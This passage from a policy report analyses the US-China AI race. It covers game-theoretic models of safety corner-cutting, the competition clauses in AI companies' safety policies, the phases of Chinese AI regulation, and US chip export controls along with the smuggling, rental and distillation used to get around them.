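The last formula comes from the second team's choice. To overtake the leader, it must set its safety Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so at that level the second team gains nothing by overtaking. In all three cases, s is capped at 1.

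### Two teams, worked through

Suppose two teams have maximum enmity (e = 1), and µ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2.

- With no information, both choose s = 2 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1. Team A wins by 0.5 to 0.2, with no risk of disaster.
- With private information, each divides its capability by 2, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. Team A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.
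- With public information, A sees that it leads by only 0.3 and cuts its safety to 0.3. It still wins, but the risk is 70 per cent.

If B's capability were 0.4 instead, Team A would still choose 0.75 knowing only its own capability. If it also knew B's, it would see a lead of 1.1 and take every precaution. Learning a rival's position therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a one-sided race safer.

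To see which effect is larger, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams with e = 1 and µ of at least 2, the risk is 4/(3µ²) with private information and (µ − 1)³/(3µ²) − µ/3 + 1 with public information. The table shows results from their formulas for this case and several others.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
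|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, with enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| The same as the first, but skill matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| The same as the first, but with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public information is usually the most dangerous because two teams are often close in skill. With private information, a reckless team wins only if its rivals are also weak, which is rarer when skill varies a lot. The exception is the last row, where enmity and differences in skill are both small and public information is safer than private.

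Nobody has measured e or µ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model's most robust result is that lowering enmity never raises the risk, whatever the teams know.

### Which assumptions reverse the result

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. State i's chance of beating state j is

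e^(mkᵢ) ÷ (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

Luck can reverse the finding about information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. At lower values, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. States that learn they are far apart still compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm from close rivals learning that they are close.

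The early work on the atomic bomb is one of their examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although some physicists still feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but by 1942 the country was also at war, which would have encouraged secrecy and haste anyway.

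The danger also grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. This is realistic for AI because several developers may test powerful systems before anyone has clearly won. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. When states have no information, maximum enmity and equal responsibility for the outcome, they lower their safety level by up to half compared with a race in which only the winner's care matters.

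*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn before they deploy a risky technology. When enmity is high and the trailing state is nearly as capable as the leader, the trailing state is willing to gamble, and the risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state usually holds back, and catching up makes the race riskier. On this account, an American lead over China could be either safer or more dangerous than a tie.

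In their model, safety research can also backfire. A state might use a limited system with a 5 per cent risk of disaster because a more powerful version carries a 30 per cent risk. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent, the state might decide to use it, which would triple the risk it runs. Once the state is using the powerful version, further safety improvements eventually bring the total risk down.

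A more basic disagreement is about what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both cut safety efforts to a minimum. This follows from assuming that governments value being ahead of a rival more than being safe. Other theorists, whose work *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses, see a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer mutual restraint to winning and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. Evidence that the rival is holding back would change a government's choice in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

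### Companies racing each other

Most of the developers racing to build advanced AI are companies, and their closest competitors are often in the same country. Rival companies want customers and profits, and one government can impose the same rule on all of them, whereas rival states have no government above them. A model of a race between companies may therefore be a poor guide to a race between states, and vice versa.

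*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule designed to serve the companies' joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

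In this scenario, speed affects the risk more than the share of computing power used for safety. If each company raised that share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall only to about 54 per cent. One company slowing down alone would also reduce the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

These figures depend on the 18 months and the 75 per cent, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition at whatever level would make the companies race that fast, so the model cannot prove that competition is the reason for their speed. It does show that impatience and a disregard for shared danger would not be enough to explain that speed.

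*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how danger can make rivals more careful. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both their profits. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies race, and by 10 per cent if both keep pace with safety knowledge. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, two equally advanced companies are better off keeping pace once that risk exceeds about 10 per cent a year.

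Each company may still be tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the danger is low enough, and that perpetual racing is not an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. In between, either outcome can last, so the result depends heavily on what each company expects of the other.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. But in the 2013 model, public knowledge usually raised the risk. The results differ because the 2013 teams choose only once, while these companies can watch each other and respond. Repeated choice seems more realistic for AI companies, which release one AI system after another.

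In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support, and that critics worry government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

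Some companies have written exceptions for competition into their safety policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor's system already posed a serious danger, its own would add little to it.

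That reasoning may be sound for one company, but if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. An American competitor could trigger these clauses as easily as a Chinese one, so they are better evidence of rivalry between companies than between states. They are also evidence only that the companies expected pressure to relax their safeguards, not that they had relaxed them.

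### Four periods of Chinese policy

China is the best-documented case of a government changing its AI rules as its position in the technology contest changed. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan divided China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods and argued that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel vulnerable.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Rules |
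|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Few rules for AI |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, perhaps ahead in some areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; a wider crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI; a national AI law delayed |
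| Since early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek | Weak | Labels for AI-generated content; closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The clearest change came in 2023. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, published draft rules for generative AI. They required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars discussed the draft and published proposed changes, and large technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final rules, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

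The order of signatures on the final rules also suggests a change in priorities. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, came second, just after the internet regulator. Singer and Sheehan explain that this order is one measure of an agency's influence in China.

This sequence fits their explanation, but the strict draft came out five months after ChatGPT. If the shock of falling behind had been enough to loosen policy, the regulator would presumably not have proposed such demanding rules. Between April and July, experts told officials that the draft was unworkable, and youth unemployment peaked. Either could have changed officials' minds regardless of competition with the United States. Street protests over COVID restrictions the previous winter had also made economic recovery more urgent for the government.

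The economy is also a strong alternative explanation for the crackdown. Growth recovered sharply in 2021, which made it easier for leaders to impose costs on business. Their targets included private tutoring companies, the ride-hailing company Didi and the financial firm Ant Group, and confidence in Chinese AI does little to explain the action against tutoring companies.

The technological confidence and economic explanations predict different levels of regulation in the first and last periods, which helps to separate them. Before 2020, growth was fairly strong but AI rules were light, which fits the confidence explanation if leaders felt they had to catch up. However, the technology was also new, and officials had not yet worked out how to regulate it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the government introduced labelling rules and some of the company's staff reportedly surrendered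 their passports, even though the economy was weak. This also favours the confidence explanation, but the measures were much milder than the earlier crackdown, and economic weakness may have limited them.

Chinese rules are also an imperfect measure of care in the models' sense. Most of them control what people can read and say, and a government can relax censorship without accepting a greater risk of accidents. During the looser period after ChatGPT, more Chinese experts close to the government began to warn about losing control of AI. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen companies in China announced safety commitments similar to those international companies made in Seoul in 2024. Fear of falling behind probably contributed to the softer rules of 2023, but there is little evidence that it made Chinese developers less careful about catastrophic risks.

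### China as an American argument against rules

American politicians and companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year, according to Transformer, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. Facebook was then under scrutiny because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data.

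The argument became more prominent after ChatGPT. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them. Competition with China was therefore probably not the decisive reason for the bill's defeat.

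Federal officials have more directly cited the race as a reason to regulate AI less. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden's AI order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The 2025 AI Action Plan, which presents AI as a race for global dominance, calls for removing regulatory barriers and discourages states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that year, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

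*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and companies use the language of national security strategically to limit regulation. The quotations show that officials and companies use the argument, but not how much difference it makes. An investor in AI start-ups would want to avoid costly safety tests even if China had no AI industry. Trump's officials also favour deregulation in industries where China is not the main competitor.

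Rivalry has also led the United States to add rules. Its export controls are among the strictest regulations that American chip companies face, and the Action Plan, which opposes domestic barriers, recommends tighter enforcement of those controls. Fear of China therefore seems to weaken rules that slow American companies but strengthen rules that slow Chinese ones. The weakening of domestic rules has limits, though, as California has since brought an AI safety law into force.

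Lawfare's legal scholars accept that an American lead in AI has some value and that governments can reasonably protect it. But they argue that a marginal benefit doesn't justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies. By that standard, someone who opposes a safety test because of China should estimate how long the test would delay American companies and how much harm the delay would do, rather than speak only of winning or losing the race.

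### Is talk of a race itself dangerous?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. They warn that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They also look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

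Talk of a race can cause harm even when it is inaccurate. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development goals. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals who could have kept pace with safety may end up racing because each has come to expect the other to race.

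There is some anecdotal evidence that this is already happening. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the United States published its Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening words about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that any Chinese rule changed as a result.

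The main reply is that the race is real and that losing it to a less careful or more repressive rival would be worse than running it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the survival of the free world is at stake. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* is generally more sceptical of race talk, but concedes that if a better outcome is impossible, "second-best would be for the good guys to win a race".

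Whether racing reduces the risk of disaster depends on how much care the more careful side gives up and how much that improves its chance of winning. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, its rival has a 40 per cent chance if it wins, and each is equally likely to win. The total risk is 25 per cent.

The careful developer now cuts some tests, which doubles its risk to 20 per cent. If this raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, the total risk falls slightly, to 24 per cent. If its chance of winning rises only to 70 per cent, the total risk rises to 26 per cent. The total also rises to 26 per cent if the developer's chance of winning reaches 80 per cent but its rival cuts tests in response, raising the rival's risk from 40 to 50 per cent. So the reply can be correct only if a small loss of care gives a large advantage and the rival doesn't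 cut tests too.

Someone might accept a higher risk of disaster to keep China from winning, even if Chinese developers were just as careful. That is enmity in the 2013 model, and Andreessen's view implies a very high level of it. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, whether that risk is worth taking depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than nuclear bombs and whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival. Being first to the atomic bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference during the Cold War.

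Someone who fears a Chinese victory might not want to slow down if waiting has its own dangers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge how close a rival is. If that period is more dangerous, faster development could reduce the risk by shortening it, but developers would also have less time to find out whether their systems were safe.

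## Can one country hold the other back with export controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese developers now have far less computing power than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, the chips made in 2026 by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Yet Chinese models remain only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese developers have found several ways around the controls.

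The controls have also led China's government to limit purchases of American chips, even when the US government allows the sale, and to restrict exports of materials and technology that other countries need.

### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Few companies can make either. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM outside China.

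TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. A manufacturer that can't buy ASML's best machines has to print fine circuits with older ones, which takes more steps and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC can with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects no Chinese substitute for ASML's advanced machines until after 2030.

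Most of these suppliers are foreign, but American law applies to many of them because it also covers goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, fined the German company Bosch $36 million in June 2026 for sales to Huawei. The goods were sensors and car software made outside the United States, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

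China also has leverage. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models.

### American rules since 2022

BIS sets many of its limits in total processing performance (TPP):

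TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | Change | Threshold or condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | TPP of 4,800 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, in force from 17 November | TPP of 4,800 at any connection speed, or 1,600 for densely packed chips |
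| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Memory speed per unit of area |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Worldwide licensing, with countries in tiers |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Stops sales to China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces the end of the diffusion rule | None |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia pays the government 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Shipments to China of no more than half those to US customers |
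| November 2026 | Limits on renting out chips abroad | TPP of 12,000,000 per data centre |

The early rules had a stated military purpose. BIS (2023) wrote that the October 2023 changes would further restrict technology China could use to modernise its armed forces. Washington applied the limits to commercial buyers too, because armies can use the same chips that run search engines.

The AI diffusion rule was far broader, covering chips and the weights of certain closed AI models, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Trump's officials abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, saying it would stifle innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues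 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Policy on individual chips changed direction repeatedly. Trump stopped and then restarted H20 sales in 2025, and on 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The January 2026 rule caps shipments to China (Federal Register, 2026). BIS also required an independent laboratory to test each shipment and Chinese buyers to screen their customers.

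By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The figures come from normally confidential records, whose release the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

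An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would have given China at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents. But Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had since sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

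### Stockpiles, redesigned chips and smuggling

Buyers can stock up before a control takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rule. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. A stockpile only delays the effect of a control, and Epoch AI expects the foreign memory to run out in 2026.

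With a fixed threshold, chip designers also know exactly what they may sell. Nvidia's H800 met the 2022 limits because it had slower connections to other chips than the H100. After the 2023 rule restricted the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which has a total processing performance of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. The H20 is poor for training a large model but good for running one, because running a model depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory.

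Smugglers can bring in chips that couldn't be sold legally in China even if they were redesigned. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the data centre use 1.4 kilowatts, that is about a million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), gives a figure of $10 billion for smuggled chips. At $40,000 each, that would buy 250,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would use much less than 1.5 gigawatts. The estimates may cover different chips and periods, and smugglers don't disclose their sales, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

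The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought many Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024 as part of an inquiry into whether foreign companies were diverting chips to China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)). BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its list of restricted buyers in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that his company had broken no trade laws.

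Chipmaking equipment also gets past export controls, including through established companies. In February 2026, the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending about $126 million of equipment to a restricted Chinese customer through South Korea. The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, so the customer had the machines years before the penalty.

### Renting chips abroad

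Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. Many companies read the controls as covering the shipment of chips but not their use over the internet, so Chinese customers rented computing power in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) traces the opportunity to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the diffusion rule and left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, BIS issued guidance that subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they were, had needed licences since 2023.

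The November 2026 rule closes much of the rental gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites. A Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred H100s, but not the tens of thousands of chips it would need to train a leading model.

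The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them in foreign data centres.

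### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also benefit from restricted chips by using models that American companies trained on them. They can do this through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. Developers pay for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. But a model trained this way doesn't acquire all the abilities of the original, and its developers still need chips to train and run it.

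On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used 12 American models to produce training data and that Moonshot used 18. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, though they acknowledge that developers elsewhere also use it.

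China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was common worldwide, accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" and threatened countermeasures (Associated Press, 2026). It also said Washington was politicising a normal technical and commercial matter (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

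In its July statement, the ministry made this defence and flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The denial is hard to believe, because Alibaba researchers described in April 2025 how they had used OpenAI's models to generate training material. But published research doesn't prove the much larger covert operation that the American agencies allege.

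Accounts differ on how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Even the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

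Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it helps a developer follow more than lead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation could still weaken the chip controls considerably if their aim is to keep China several years behind.

### How short of chips is China?

Outside estimates of Huawei's output are fairly similar. The Council on Foreign Relations uses assumptions generous to Huawei, and the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from another think tank, the Institute for Progress.

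| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output of computing power | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Under 4% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, counting only chips with Chinese HBM | About 0.5% | Nvidia |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 4% | Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress | 1–2% | US production |

These percentages cover one company's new chips, and Chinese developers have other sources. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study published on 2 December 2026, adds up these sources, including computing power rented abroad. It projects that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power installed as Chinese companies can use. Huawei's disadvantage in production is much larger, at roughly 25 to 1. American chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled, probably explain much of the difference between the two ratios.

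Memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei. Epoch AI breaks down its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 by where the memory comes from:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower memory | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected production to fall from 805,000 chips that year to about 300,000 in 2026 unless smuggling or Chinese memory made up for the shortage. Epoch AI's figure is five times higher, largely because Huawei redesigned a chip to work with slower memory. The redesigned chip can process a user's prompt efficiently but is less suited to producing the answer. The controls therefore reduced what each chip could do more than the number of chips.

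Chinese developers' statements and actions also point to a shortage. DeepSeek, whose head had complained about chip bans in 2024, later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. It could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The applications to sell 3.4 million American chips also suggest strong demand, though sellers may have asked for more than they expected to get.

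Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that recent breakthroughs had eased the effects of the controls and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei sells replacements for the restricted products, so Ren has an interest in sounding confident.

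### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, but the controls gave that industry customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Under Epoch AI's price assumptions, Nvidia's B300 offers more than three times as much processing power per dollar as Huawei's best chip. Nvidia's software is also easier to use, so few Chinese companies would have chosen Huawei's chips for demanding work if they could have bought Nvidia's freely. Companies that use Huawei's chips find faults in the software, which Huawei can then fix, and their experience helps Huawei learn what the next chip needs. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could help Huawei improve faster than its published plans suggest, although the cycle has barely begun.

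Memory production is growing especially fast. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The AI boom has made HBM profitable everywhere, so CXMT might have expanded even without export controls, but it would have had to compete with better Korean memory.

The same controls took away Huawei's best suppliers. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Without controls, Huawei would probably have fewer customers at home but could make much better chips. China therefore makes more of what it uses, but these products are still worse than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

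### China's own controls

China has also restricted American chips. In 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In August 2026 Beijing approved the first deliveries of H200s to ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, because it is accepting less computing power now to guarantee Chinese manufacturers a market.

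China's strongest leverage over other countries is in raw materials. According to BIS, China dominates the processing of critical minerals and is the leading producer of 30 out of 44 of them. They include rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for motors, weapons and electronics. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025 and announced much broader controls that October.

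The threat got results within weeks. BIS had just extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, to close what it called "a significant loophole". After a trade deal in November 2025, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended this ownership rule for the same period. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* confirms that the American suspension was part of the deal. China kept some restrictions. Asked whether China would relax its curbs on magnet exports to the United States, a commerce ministry spokesperson said only that the country promoted "compliant trade", according to China Daily.

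Several Chinese measures in 2026 were explicit replies to American ones. In June China barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities after Washington added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", according to China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in August China put controls on drone exports to the United States, partly in response to an American ban on importing Chinese drones.

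On 16 October 2026 China went further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Chinese companies have won foreign users largely by releasing their models openly, so strict controls would reduce China's influence. That may be why the ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

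### Buying time or deepening the race?

Supporters of controls argue that even a temporary lead in computing power could be decisive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy of using controls to restrict China's supply of chips while the United States and its partners build up their own. The argument is strongest if AI will soon be able to improve itself without human help. Some supporters, including Anthropic, also think the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too.

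Opponents, including Huang, think AI will keep improving gradually. They argue that tighter controls push China to replace American chips, while selling it chips keeps it dependent. They also warn that controls cost American companies revenue and invite retaliation. But The Cipher Brief notes that critics of the sales worry American companies could end up financing the Chinese AI that replaces them.

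Rhodium Group estimated the effects of this choice in two scenarios. In the first, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratios compare computing power in the United States with what Chinese companies can use.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
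|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If American computing power is the same in both scenarios, strict controls leave Chinese companies with about 70 per cent less computing power by 2030 than rentals would when Chinese production grows slowly, but only 40 per cent less when it grows fast. Controls therefore achieve much less if they also cause the fast growth. For example, if strict controls led to fast growth and rentals to slow growth, the gap between American and Chinese computing power in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy.

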